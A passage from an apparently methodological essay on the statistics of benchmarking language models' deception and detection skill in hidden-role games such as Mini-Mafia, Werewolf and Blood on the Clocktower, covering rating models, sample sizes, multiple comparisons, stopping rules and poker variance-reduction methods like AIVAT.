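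As detectives, the models differ mainly in whether they reveal their role. GPT-5 Mini did so in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of games, while Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role at all in 69.9% of games. A mafioso facing a silent detective has no accusation to answer and may win without telling a convincing lie.

This would badly distort a deception score based on raw wins. When DeepSeek was the mafioso and the villager, replacing a DeepSeek detective with Llama raised the mafioso's win rate from 30% to 83%. With Grok in those roles, the same kind of swap raised it from 8% to 72%. Suppose two identical copies of DeepSeek each play 100 games as the mafioso. One faces Llama as the detective in 30 games and the other in 10, and DeepSeek is the detective in the rest. Their expected win rates would be 46% and 35%. The formula would give both copies the same m, because it attributes the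 extra wins to Llama's low d.

### What Mini-Mafia leaves out

The formula fits worst where it predicts the mafioso will usually win. Its derivation assumes a small gap between m and d, so it should fail when the gap is large. A silent detective may also break the assumption behind v, since a perceptive villager can't respond to evidence nobody has given.

In every game, the same model played at least two of the three roles. Ten models can fill three roles in 1,000 ways, and 720 of these use three different models. The experiment included none of those 720, so the Sonnet–Llama–DeepSeek prediction above is untested. If villagers tend to trust messages written in their own style, the formula may do worse on games with three different models than it did on the held-out games.

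Mini-Mafia is also much simpler than ordinary Mafia. There is one vote, no partner to protect, and a limit of 200 characters per message. Costa and Vicente suggest a first step towards the full game, in which the mafioso kills one of the other three players at random, so the detective survives two times in three. If the detective dies and the two villagers learn nothing from the discussion, the mafioso has a 2/3 chance of surviving the vote. For a mafioso who wins 30% of games against a living detective, the overall chance would then be

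2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 2/3 = 42%.

The extra 12 points come from a lucky kill, not from better lying. The proposal also includes a term for a mafioso who accuses a villager, but nobody has fitted this version to data yet.

### When overall results form a cycle

Giving each model a single rating means assuming that the models can be ranked from best to worst. With three role parameters, their overall results can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if each model's skills never change. The next table gives an example with three invented models that follow the Mini-Mafia formula.

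| Model | Deceiving (m) | Disclosing (d) | Sensitivity (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |

Suppose each model in a pair is the mafioso in half of their games, while the other model fills both village roles. When A is the mafioso against B, its logit is 0.5 × (−1 + 1) = 0, so it wins 50% of those games. When B is the mafioso against A, its logit is 0.5 × (1 − 2.5) = −0.75, so B wins 32% and A wins 68%. Overall, A wins 59% of its games against B. By the same calculation, B wins 60% against C, and C wins 57% against A.

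If all pairs play the same number of games, a Bradley–Terry fit puts the three models within ten Elo points of one another and predicts roughly even contests. If A and B play three times as many games as the other pairs, A comes first, 27 points ahead of C, although C usually beats A. Tripling the games between B and C instead puts B first, and tripling those between C and A puts C first, even though the models play the same way in every case.

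The deceivers always rank B, C, A because their order depends only on m. But B, the best deceiver, comes last overall when A and B play most often. Separate parameters remove the confusion in this example because the cycle comes from combining roles.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposed a more general remedy, called multidimensional Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles. The Mini-Mafia formula happens to produce the same structure. Subtracting B's logit as the mafioso against A from A's logit as the mafioso against B gives

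(v_A d_A − v_B d_B) + (m_A v_B − m_B v_A).

The first bracket is an ordinary rating gap, with v × d as the rating. The second depends on A's deception against B's judgment and B's deception against A's judgment, and it can create a cycle.

Neither approach helps if the ranking of deceivers changes with their opponents. For example, a single m for each model can't reproduce the reversal between DeepSeek and Grok in Mini-Mafia if both villagers have a positive v. Researchers would need to add deceiver parameters or limit their claim to particular opponents.

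### Equilibrium ratings

Average ratings also depend on which models are in the tournament. If two more copies of B join the three invented models, A's average win rate rises to 55% because it plays more games against a model it usually beats. C's falls to 45%, which puts it below A even though C still beats A.

In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on leaderboards where models answer users' prompts. They simulated developers who kept adding whichever model would get the highest Elo rating, and the new models increasingly specialised in the skills that the prompts tested most often. The researchers propose an alternative to Elo based on game theory.

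If two people each choose a model to enter in a match, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies, usually random mixtures of models, that neither person could improve on by switching. A model's rating is the amount a person would gain by switching to it from their equilibrium strategy while the other person's strategy stayed the same. Since nobody can gain by switching, the highest possible rating is zero.

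For the three-model cycle, the equilibrium is to choose A about 37% of the time, B 28% and C 34%. All three get a rating of zero, which shows that none is best overall. A fourth model that won 40% of its games against each of them would get −0.10, because switching to it would lower the win rate by ten percentage points. Adding copies of B would split its 28% among all the copies without changing any rating.

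Liu and colleagues' version has three players. One chooses prompts and scores higher when those prompts clearly separate the models. The other two choose models, and one of them is penalized for copying the other's choice. Such games can have many equilibria, so the method also needs a rule for picking one.

A common rule is to pick the most evenly spread mixture, but copies distort that too. If the options are A and three copies of B, an even spread puts 75% of the weight on B. Liu and colleagues changed the measure of spread so that identical options count as one. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents another method that is unaffected by copies and works with any number of players.

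### Werewolf on Kaggle's Game Arena

Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle introduced equilibrium ratings for Werewolf in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a leaderboard with one equilibrium rating per model, calculated on 22 January. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places.

Game Arena's poker results, which use ordinary averages, show why giving weak opponents less weight can be useful. Grok 4 came third among ten models, with 27 bb/100, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that it won a majority of matches against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from large wins in a few pairings, and it beat the last-placed model, GPT-5 mini, in 90% of their matches.

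A single equilibrium rating has a different weakness as a measure of deception, because it pools all the roles. The documentation for *polarix*, Google DeepMind's library for calculating these ratings, has an example with five agents and three tasks. The highest-rated agent is good at all the tasks but not the best at any of them. Similarly, a model could top a Werewolf leaderboard without being the best at playing a werewolf.

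*Carrot Parsnip* describes a small hidden-role game in which this may have happened. Five models played 250 games, and Grok 4.1 Fast won by far the most, 71 of its 100. The text attributes this to its skill at finding the hidden player, the Parsnip. The column headings in the results appear to swap the two roles, but if the text is right, Grok won 78% of its games as a detector, while no other model won more than 32%. As the deceiver it won 64%, while Llama 4 Maverick won 76%. With 50 games each as deceiver, the 12-point difference has a standard error of 9 points, so it's unclear which model deceives better, and Grok's lead in total wins is little evidence either way.

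Unlike the public leaderboard, the full Game Arena report splits each model's Werewolf rating into contributions from four roles. Both Gemini models had positive contributions in all four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had negative contributions as the seer, and GPT-5 mini had negative contributions in every role. However, the published error bars cover only the total rating, so readers can't tell whether a small lead in the werewolf role is more than luck.

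Separate ratings also need more data, because a model plays each role in only some of its games. In Foaster's Werewolf tournament, each of the seven models played ten matches against every other model, or 60 in total. If a model was on the werewolf side in half of them, its win rate on that side would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

*Game Arena*'s newer skill profiles don't solve the pooling problem either. For *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), 15 AI researchers rated how much each game on the platform requires each of six abilities, including social reasoning and reasoning under uncertainty. Evaluators can use these ratings to describe a model by ability instead of by one Elo score. But like He and colleagues' "deception" tag, each rating applies to a whole game rather than to one side.

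Equilibrium ratings also change what a claim about deception means, because the equilibrium calculation sets each opponent's weight. In the claim p(A | G, T, O), the opponents O are the models given weight at the equilibrium, and a strong new entrant can change O for every model being rated. Equilibrium ratings are reasonable for finding the strongest player in a pool, but less suitable for tracking whether one model has become more deceptive over time or estimating how it would do against a specific group of people.

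### Separating failed games from lost ones

A model can also lose because it runs out of time or keeps making invalid moves. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, estimates the chance of such a failure separately from the chance of winning a game that ends normally. It calls avoiding failures "reliability", which is different from the statistical reliability of a leaderboard, and winning valid games "proficiency". It covers about 38,000 *TextArena* matches across 30 two-player games, with 57 models and human players.

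Suppose model A never fails and wins half its games, while model B fails in 20% of its games and wins 60% of the rest. If every failure counts as a loss and the opponents never fail, B's overall win rate is 0.8 × 60% = 48%. A has the higher overall win rate, but B wins more often in the games it finishes.

Deleting the failed games could create a new bias. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that illegal moves in Game Arena's chess matches became more common late in the game, especially among weaker models whose positions were getting worse. Deleting games that end in illegal moves would remove many that the model was already losing. The workshop framework describes failures and results with a shared set of underlying skills, so it can account for a link between them.

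Hidden-role games would need a different version, because one player's failure usually doesn't end the game. In Game Arena's Werewolf, a model that repeatedly gives an unreadable reply forfeits its turn and the others play on. A seer who forfeits a turn may never report what it knows, which helps the werewolves as much as a silent detective helps the mafia in Mini-Mafia. A rating model could include the number of forfeited turns on each side as a separate term, so that a deceiver gets less credit for wins that came from its opponents' technical errors.

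## How many games a claim needs

A better rating model gets more information out of each game, but it can't make up for playing too few games. The number of games needed to support a claim depends mainly on the difference in skill between the models being compared, and researchers can calculate it before playing any.

### The sample-size formula

Let p_A and p_B be two models' true win rates as the deceiver, and let g be the gap between them. If each model plays n games, the observed gap has a standard error of

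SE = √([p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/n).

At the 5% level, an observed gap between two models is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the models are equally good, luck alone produces such a gap in 5% of experiments. Luck can also make a real gap look too small to detect. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

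The observed gap roughly follows a bell curve centred on g, and 80% of that curve lies above g − 0.84 SE. The test therefore has 80% power when g − 0.84 SE equals 1.96 SE, which means that g = 2.80 SE. Substituting the formula for SE and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/g².

7.85 is 2.80 squared. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives a more general version for question-and-answer tests, and the *evalci* software library has a function for the calculation. The table gives the results when model B wins half its games. The Elo column shows the gap between the two models' ratings as deceivers, assuming they face the same opponents.

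| A's true win rate (B's is 50%) | Elo gap | Games per model as deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 241 | 36 |
| 70% | 147 | 90 |
| 65% | 108 | 170 |
| 60% | 70 | 385 |
| 55% | 35 | 1,560 |
| 52% | 14 | 9,800 |

Only games as the deceiver count, and a game in which one model plays both werewolves counts once.

The formula also gives the smallest gap that can be detected with a fixed number of games. Near a 50% win rate, with n games per model and 80% power, that gap is about 1.98/√n. This is 36 percentage points for 30 games and 20 points for 96 games, the number each model played as the impostor in Ahn and colleagues' tournament.

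Small experiments also exaggerate the gaps they find. With 30 games per model, the standard error of the gap is about 13 points, so only an observed gap of more than 25 points counts as significant. If A's true lead is 10 points, the test will detect it only 12% of the time, and when it does, the published estimate will be at least two and a half times too large.

These figures are the number of games needed to show that A wins more often than B by any amount. To show that A leads by at least some margin δ, researchers replace g with g − δ in the formula. If A wins 60% of its games and B wins 50%, showing a lead of at least 5 percentage points takes about 1,540 games per model instead of 385.

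Games that strongly favour one side also need larger samples. In seven-player Werewolf without special roles, the baseline win rate for two deceivers is 77.1%. A model 70 Elo points better than this baseline would win 83.5% of its games. Detecting that difference of only 6.4 percentage points would take about 610 games per model.

Comparing two deceivers takes more games than comparing two models that play each other. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates that detecting a 50-point Elo gap takes 356 games between two models. Two deceivers never face each other, so researchers have to compare their results against the same detectors. Both results are noisy, so detecting the same gap takes about 750 games per model.

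### Comparing many models

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison, but ranking 18 models involves 153 comparisons, one for each pair. If all 18 were equally good, testing each pair separately would still produce seven or eight "significant" differences on average.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. The rate would have been 26% if the six tests were independent, but tests that share models tend to give false positives in the same simulations.

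The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. For 153 pairs, the observed gap must exceed 3.59 standard errors instead of 1.96. The next table shows how many games it then takes to tell a 60% win rate from 50%, with 80% power for any given pair.

| Models in the ranking | Pairs | Games per model as deceiver |
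|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 385 |
| 4 | 6 | 590 |
| 7 | 21 | 740 |
| 12 | 66 | 870 |
| 18 | 153 | 960 |

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and finds at least as many real differences. It applies the Bonferroni threshold to the strongest result, then a slightly easier threshold to each next strongest, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold. If every model has played the same number of independent games, Tukey's test is another option.

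These corrections change conclusions even in large evaluations. Mandujano Reyes compared six small language models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three narrowly failed under another equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. *evalci* reanalysed nine models' scores on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the 8 gaps between neighbouring ranks, each between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points, were not significant after Holm's correction. No hidden-role tournament has close to 14,042 games per model, so even much larger gaps between neighbours can be luck.

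Researchers can avoid most of these extra games by naming a few comparisons before the games begin. Someone who only wants to know whether a new model deceives better than its predecessor has one comparison to make, however many other models are in the tournament.

### Picking the winner afterwards

Correcting for all pairwise comparisons makes it safer to claim that the top model is better than another, but the top model's score will still be too high on average, a bias known as the winner's curse.

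If 18 equally good deceivers, each with a true win rate of 50%, play 100 games each, every measured win rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest of the 18 is on average 1.82 standard errors above the true rate, so the leader will win about 59% of its games on average, and the last-placed model about 41%. Reducing the leader's expected overestimate to below 2 points would take about 2,070 games per model.

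Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 leaderboards for tasks such as programming and customer service. The top scores were an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowered their scores to 78.3%. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

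Xu and colleagues correct the top score with a version of the bootstrap. The method repeatedly draws a sample smaller than the original task set, finds the winner in that sample, and measures how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full set. It then scales down the average excess to match the full set's lower noise and subtracts the result from the top score. To test the method, they ranked models on half of each task set and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

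The same samples also show how often each model comes first. Each of the two SWE-bench leaders came first in only about 30% of them, and Xu and colleagues put 13 models in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the data. This would be a sensible way to present hidden-role rankings too. But the method assumes every model attempts the same tasks, so it would need some adapting for games with different opponents and roles.

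In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer another remedy. They add a controlled amount of randomness to the choice of winner, which lets them calculate confidence intervals that stay valid after the choice.

For a game tournament, the simplest solution is to play new games. Researchers can use the tournament to pick the apparent best deceiver, then run new games and report only the win rate from those. The new games also give a fair test against a rival chosen in advance, with no need to correct for the pairs in the original tournament. If new games are too expensive, multiplying the leader's advantage by the leaderboard's reliability is a rough substitute.

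### Stopping when ahead

Language model games cost money, so researchers may be tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once one model is significantly ahead. Each check adds another chance of a false positive. If two models are equally good, testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points gives a 14% chance of declaring a difference. With 20 checks, the chance is about 25%. Someone who kept playing and testing indefinitely would eventually get a significant result from two identical models.

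The simplest protection is to fix the number of games in advance. Clinical trials often use a stricter threshold that allows for early checks. With five planned checks, the gap must exceed 2.41 standard errors at the check that ends the experiment. Telling 60% from 50% then takes up to about 470 games per model instead of 385, but the experiment may stop much sooner if the real gap is large.

Public leaderboards have no planned end, because their operators keep adding games. *Anytime-valid* methods control the false-alarm rate whenever someone checks the results. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026), every model attempts the whole test repeatedly, and the leaderboard adds an arrow from A to B only once enough evidence shows that A is better by more than a chosen margin. After every round, the chance of even one false arrow stays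 below a chosen limit. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) takes a similar approach to models' ranks. Anytime-valid methods usually need more games to support a claim than an experiment of fixed length does.

Researchers can also stop once the estimate is precise enough, whichever model is ahead. For example, they could stop when the 95% interval for the gap extends no more than 10 points either way, which takes about 190 games per model near a 50% win rate. This is much safer than stopping when one model leads, because the width of the interval depends mainly on the number of games.

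*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this kind of rule within a Bayesian analysis, arguing that the conclusions remain valid whatever made the researcher stop, because they depend only on the prior and the data. That is correct on Bayesian terms, but the rule doesn't limit how often a researcher will report a difference that doesn't exist. If the models are equal, a team that stops as soon as A has a 95% probability of being better will wrongly report that A is better more than 5% of the time.

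Stopping early also makes experiments harder to reproduce. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) points out that the stopping point depends on the results, so two runs of the same evaluation can end at different times.

### Games that share opponents or prompts

The sample-size formula treats every game as independent, but games against the same opponent are related if the claim is about detectors in general.

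Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. If each cluster has m games and the correlation between two games in the same cluster is ρ, then n games carry as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A deceiver–detector interaction with a standard deviation of 10 points makes ρ about 0.04. For 96 games against six opponents, m is 16, and the games are worth 60 independent ones. For 600 games against the same six opponents, m is 100, and they are worth only 121. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies the same principle to planning evaluations from earlier results.

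The effect can be large. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, compared 13 models on running time. Of the 78 pairs of models, 53 differed significantly when the bootstrap resampled individual results, but only 42 did when it resampled whole programming problems with all their results.

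For a hidden-role tournament, the equivalent correction is to resample whole opponents, but this works poorly with only a handful of opponents. A simpler method is to calculate A's win rate minus B's against each opponent and treat these gaps as the data. Six opponents give six data points, and the average gap then has to exceed 2.57 standard errors instead of 1.96.

Most tournaments use only one prompt, so all their games belong to a single cluster and no correction for clustering is possible. A claim about a model's general ability to deceive therefore needs games under several prompts.

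### Comparing deception with detection

Some claims are about a difference between two differences. The conclusion of the Among Us study, that progress in AI improves deception more than detection, is one of these. To test it for two models, a researcher has to calculate

(A's win rate as deceiver − B's) − (A's win rate as detector − B's).

Measuring how much the gap between two models differs across two roles combines four noisy win rates instead of two, so the variance is twice as large for the same number of games in each role. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 785 games per model in each role, or 1,570 per model. The difference is also likely to be smaller than the gap in either role. If it is 5 points, detecting it takes about 6,300 games per model.

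To show that A improved on B more at deception than at detection, calculate an interval for the difference between A's leads in the two roles, using log-odds if the roles have very different baselines. The common shortcut of testing each role separately and comparing the verdicts can mislead. For example, A might lead B by 10 points as the deceiver and by 4 points as the detector, each with a standard error of 4.5. Only the lead in deception is significant, but the difference between the leads is 6 points with a standard error of 6.4, so the data are also consistent with equal improvement.

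### Foaster's Werewolf ranking

The French startup Foaster published one of the best-known Werewolf rankings in 2025. Each game has two werewolves and four villagers, including a seer and a witch, and the players elect a mayor who breaks tied votes. One model plays both werewolves and another plays the whole village.

Each of the seven models played 60 games, about 30 of them as the werewolves. Foaster's page lists ten matches per pair of models, in series that balance the roles. With 21 pairs, that makes 210 games, which matches the total reported by the news site The Decoder. The Decoder also wrote that each pair played ten games per role, but this is wrong because it would make 420 games.

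According to The Decoder, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 63.3% and GPT-oss-120B won 15%. These rates equal 58, 38 and 9 wins in 60 games each, with Wilson intervals of 89% to 99%, 51% to 74%, and 8% to 26%. Every game has one winner, so the other four models shared the remaining 105 wins, an average of about 26 each.

GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 33 points, or five standard errors, well above the Bonferroni threshold of 3.04 standard errors for 21 pairs. The gap between last-place GPT-oss-120B and a model with 26 wins also passes, at about 3.6 standard errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's second place is less certain. Its 20-point lead over a model with 26 wins is only 2.2 standard errors, which is enough for a single planned comparison but not for 21.

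The order of the models from third to sixth place is mostly luck. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an overall Elo of 1188, Qwen3 has 1176, GPT-5-mini has 1173 and Kimi-K2 has 1130. With 60 games each, the gap between two such ratings has a standard error of at least 64 points, so even the 58-point gap between third and sixth is less than one standard error.

GPT-5's rating also understates its record. The published ratings predict that it would win about 52 of its 60 games, but it won 58. The seven ratings average exactly 1200, so Foaster probably started every model at 1200 and updated the ratings after each game. If so, GPT-5's rating was still rising when the tournament ended.

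A claim about deception has to be based on the 30 or so werewolf games. Foaster rates these separately, and GPT-5 leads with 1508. It lost only two games in the whole tournament, so it won at least 28 of its 30 as the werewolves. Even after correcting for 21 pairs of models, an exact test shows a statistically significant difference between this record and that of any model with 17 wins or fewer. Kimi-K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all have werewolf ratings below 1200, which suggests they won fewer than half. GPT-5 was therefore almost certainly better at winning as a werewolf than these four models, at least against this set of villagers.

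Winning more games as the werewolves isn't quite the same as being a better liar. Without the special roles, werewolves facing random votes would win 87% of these games, because only three villagers are left at the first vote. The seer and witch make the village much stronger, so the real baseline is lower, but nobody has measured it. GPT-5 also won at least 28 of its 30 games as the village, which may be the more impressive record given the rules.

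The werewolf ratings below GPT-5's are too close together to rank. Foaster has since added Grok-4, grok-4-fast-reasoning and a newer Kimi-K2, and the seven published ratings below GPT-5's run from 1103 to 1242. If each comes from about 30 games, the gap between two of them has a standard error of around 90 points, so the highest and lowest are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. Foaster nevertheless describes each model's werewolf play as a distinct personality. These profiles may describe real habits, but they don't help much in telling the models apart, since Grok-4 and GPT-5-mini have the same one-sentence summary.

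Foaster also measured how often the werewolves succeeded in manipulating the village. GPT-5's rate was 93% on both days. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second, and Kimi-K2's fell from 53% to 30%. The Decoder reports that the researchers attribute the decline to the growing amount of information in the game. With 30 games, each of these drops has a standard error of at least 12 points, and neither is significant alone. Several models declined together, so the pattern may be real, but the data can't show which models' rates fall fastest.

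### Clocktower Bench

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a ranking of AI models based on *Blood on the Clocktower*, a more complicated relative of Werewolf in which every player has a special role. An evil team led by a Demon tries to kill the good players before they execute the Demon. Copies of one model fill the good team and copies of another fill the evil team (Patel 2026, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*). The ranking comes from 386 games. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ranks first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

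Patel takes this to mean that Astra wins about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6. The Elo formula gives that figure for a 430-point gap, so it was probably calculated from the ratings rather than counted from games between the two models.

The precision of the lead depends on how many models shared the games. Each game involves two models, so ten models would average 77 games each. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the standard error of one rating is about 174/√(n × p(1 − p)), where n is the number of games the model played and p is its chance of winning each one. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2, which allows for some one-sided contests, the standard error is 44 points for one rating and 63 for the gap between two. The lead would be almost seven standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 310 to 550 points, or a predicted win rate of 85% to 96%.

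Even if each model had played only 20 games, the lead would be 3.5 standard errors. Luck in the games is therefore very unlikely to explain it, and Astra is almost certainly the better overall player in this set-up. Smaller gaps are less certain. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* ("The benchmark where AIs lie to win"), reports that Astra is 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, a model from March, which puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points behind Opus 4.6. With ten models, that gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, too small to be significant after correcting for 45 pairwise comparisons.

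The ranking is weaker evidence about deception, because the 430-point lead combines play on both teams. According to Blanco, OpenAI's advantage comes from the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. On the evil side, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are nearly level. If that is right, much of Astra's lead may come from being hard to fool rather than from skill at deception.

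The 92% win rate doesn't show that Astra deceives better either. If Astra and Opus 4.6 played each other equally often on each side, Astra would have to win at least 84% of its games as the evil team to reach 92% overall. But Opus 4.6 might lose that often to many other models when it plays the good team. Patel would need to compare both models' results as the evil team against the same good teams.

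The "nearly level" finding is also imprecise. With ten models, each would have played the evil team about 39 times, which is only enough to reliably detect gaps of 32 percentage points or more. Grouping models by company makes the comparison more precise, but then it no longer describes any one model. More games would be expensive, since Patel spent about $20,000 on the project, or roughly $50 per ranked game. At that price, 385 evil-side games for each of two models would cost about $40,000.

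Blanco reports that the Clocktower Bench website has published 538 games, including every player's reasoning. Other researchers could use the results to fit separate ratings for the evil and good teams, which may help determine how many games a claim needs.

A separate project, Clocktower Radio, uses the same game and already reports win rates for each side. In each match, two models play mirrored games, swapping teams. Kimi K2.6 ranks first with a Bradley–Terry rating of 1747 ± 105 from 34 matches, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro ranks second with 1743 ± 101 from 26. Their overall ratings are nearly identical, but Kimi won 74% of its games as the evil team, while MiMo won 58%. If each match includes one game on each side, this 16-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points. Kimi may well be the better deceiver, but reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 130 evil-side games per model.

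## Designs that need fewer games

In 2025, nine language models played poker against one another for five days in the PokerBattle tournament. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, OpenAI's o3 won with a profit of $36,691, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $33,641. The blinds were $10 and $20, and tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* reports 3,799 hands. o3's lead of $3,050 is about 153 big blinds, or 4 per 100 hands.

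Another match gives an idea of how much luck to expect. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that the poker program Pluribus had a win rate with a standard error of 8.8 bb/100 after 10,000 hands against five people at a time. This implies a standard deviation of 8.8 big blinds per hand (8.8 × √10,000 / 100). With the same standard deviation, the standard error after 3,799 hands would be about 14 bb/100 for one player's win rate and about 20 bb/100 for the gap between two players.

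o3's lead over Claude is therefore only a fifth of a standard error. Two equally good players would finish at least that far apart 84% of the time. The real noise was probably larger still, because TechRadar reports that most of the models played too aggressively, and bigger pots mean bigger swings. If o3 really is 4 bb/100 better, a test with 80% power would need about 760,000 hands per model, 200 times as many as they played. The tournament can support cruder comparisons. o3 won 48 bb/100 and Llama 4, which lost its whole $100,000 bankroll, lost about 132, a gap of nine standard errors.

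Poker researchers have found ways to measure skill with fewer hands, either by giving both players the same luck or by estimating the effect of luck and subtracting it from the results.

### Duplicate play

In duplicate play, two players play every deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Softmax uses duplicate play in OS Poker, a competition for AI agents. Each pair of hands uses the same shuffled deck, with the table rotated by half for the second hand.

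Suppose A holds two aces against B's two kings and wins 10 big blinds. In the second hand, B holds the aces and wins 14. Each player had the lucky cards once, but B won 4 more with them, so A is down 4 big blinds over the two hands.

Let Aᵢ be A's result with one set of cards from deal i, and Bᵢ be B's result with the same set. A's total over both hands is Aᵢ − Bᵢ, because whatever B wins in the second hand, A loses. The variance of this difference is

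V(Aᵢ − Bᵢ) = V(Aᵢ) + V(Bᵢ) − 2Cov(Aᵢ, Bᵢ).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when cards that are good for A also tend to be good for B. If both results have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the covariance is rσ². The average difference over n deals then has a variance of

2σ²(1 − r)/n.

With separate deals, the variance would be 2σ²/n, so pairing multiplies the number of deals needed by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 halves that number, and a negative correlation increases it. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives the same result for simulations that share a random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

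r depends on how much of the luck the two hands share. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves that when one agent plays the same environment twice, the covariance of the two results equals the part of the variance that comes from the environment alone. In poker, that part comes from the cards, and Cloud and Laber estimate it at 0% to 2% of the variance for most players. If their estimate is right, duplicate play reduces the number of hands needed by about 2% at most, because two players can bet and fold very differently with the same deck.

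Evaluators can also use pairing to compare two versions of one model. In *Poker Arena* (2026), three models each played ten sessions with a summary of an earlier tournament in memory and ten without it, using the same random seeds. Reusing the seeds controls for some of the luck in the cards, but ten pairs per model can detect only a large effect.

### Control variates

A control variate is a measure of luck whose true average the researcher knows. In poker, it could be how much better than average a player's starting cards were. Let Y be the result of a hand and W the luck, with an average of zero. The corrected result is Y − cW, where c is a constant. Subtracting cW doesn't change the long-run average, but it changes the variance to

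V(Y) + c²V(W) − 2c Cov(Y, W).

This is smallest when c = Cov(Y, W)/V(W). Substituting that value gives

(1 − ρ²) × V(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between luck and result. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance. Removing 90% of it, which makes each hand worth ten, takes a correlation of about 0.95. Starting cards alone are nowhere near that good a predictor, so a large saving requires correcting for luck throughout the hand.

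### AIVAT

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduces a correction that does this. It requires the exact strategy of at least one player, usually a computer program, and a value function, which estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position. The other player can be a person or a language model whose strategy is unknown.

AIVAT first corrects for the cards. Suppose a player expects to win 50 big blinds if the last card is a heart and to lose 10 if it isn't, and the chance of a heart is 20%. Before the card is dealt, the player's expected result is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2. If the card is a heart, AIVAT subtracts 48 from the final result. If it isn't, AIVAT adds 12. The average correction is 0.2 × (−48) + 0.8 × 12 = 0.

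AIVAT then replaces the actual result with a weighted average of the results for every private hand the program could have held. Each hand's weight depends on how likely the program was to bet that way with it. If the program happened to hold two aces, the result with that hand is only one of those averaged. This works because the opponent can't see the program's cards, and so would have acted the same way if the program had made the same bets with a different hand.

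Finally, AIVAT treats the program's own random choices like cards. If the program bluffs 30% of the time in some position, and its expected winnings are 8 big blinds after a bluff and 3 after a check, the average is 4.5. AIVAT subtracts 3.5 from the program's result when it bluffs and adds 1.5 when it checks, so the adjustments again average zero.

These corrections average zero even if the value function is wrong, because the calculation uses the true card probabilities. If a heart is really worth 30 big blinds instead of 50, the correction will match the actual luck less closely, but its average over hearts and other cards is still zero. A poor value function therefore makes the estimate noisier without favouring either player. Averaging over private cards doesn't bias the estimate either, because it uses the program's true strategy.

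Burch and colleagues tested each stage on a million hands in which a fairly weak poker program played itself, with a big blind of two chips.

| Method | Standard deviation of one hand | Hands needed, compared with raw results |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | 26.0 chips | 100% |
| Correcting for cards | 21.3 chips | 67% |
| Also averaging over possible hands | 16.1 chips | 38% |
| AIVAT, which also corrects for the program's choices | 8.1 chips | 10% |

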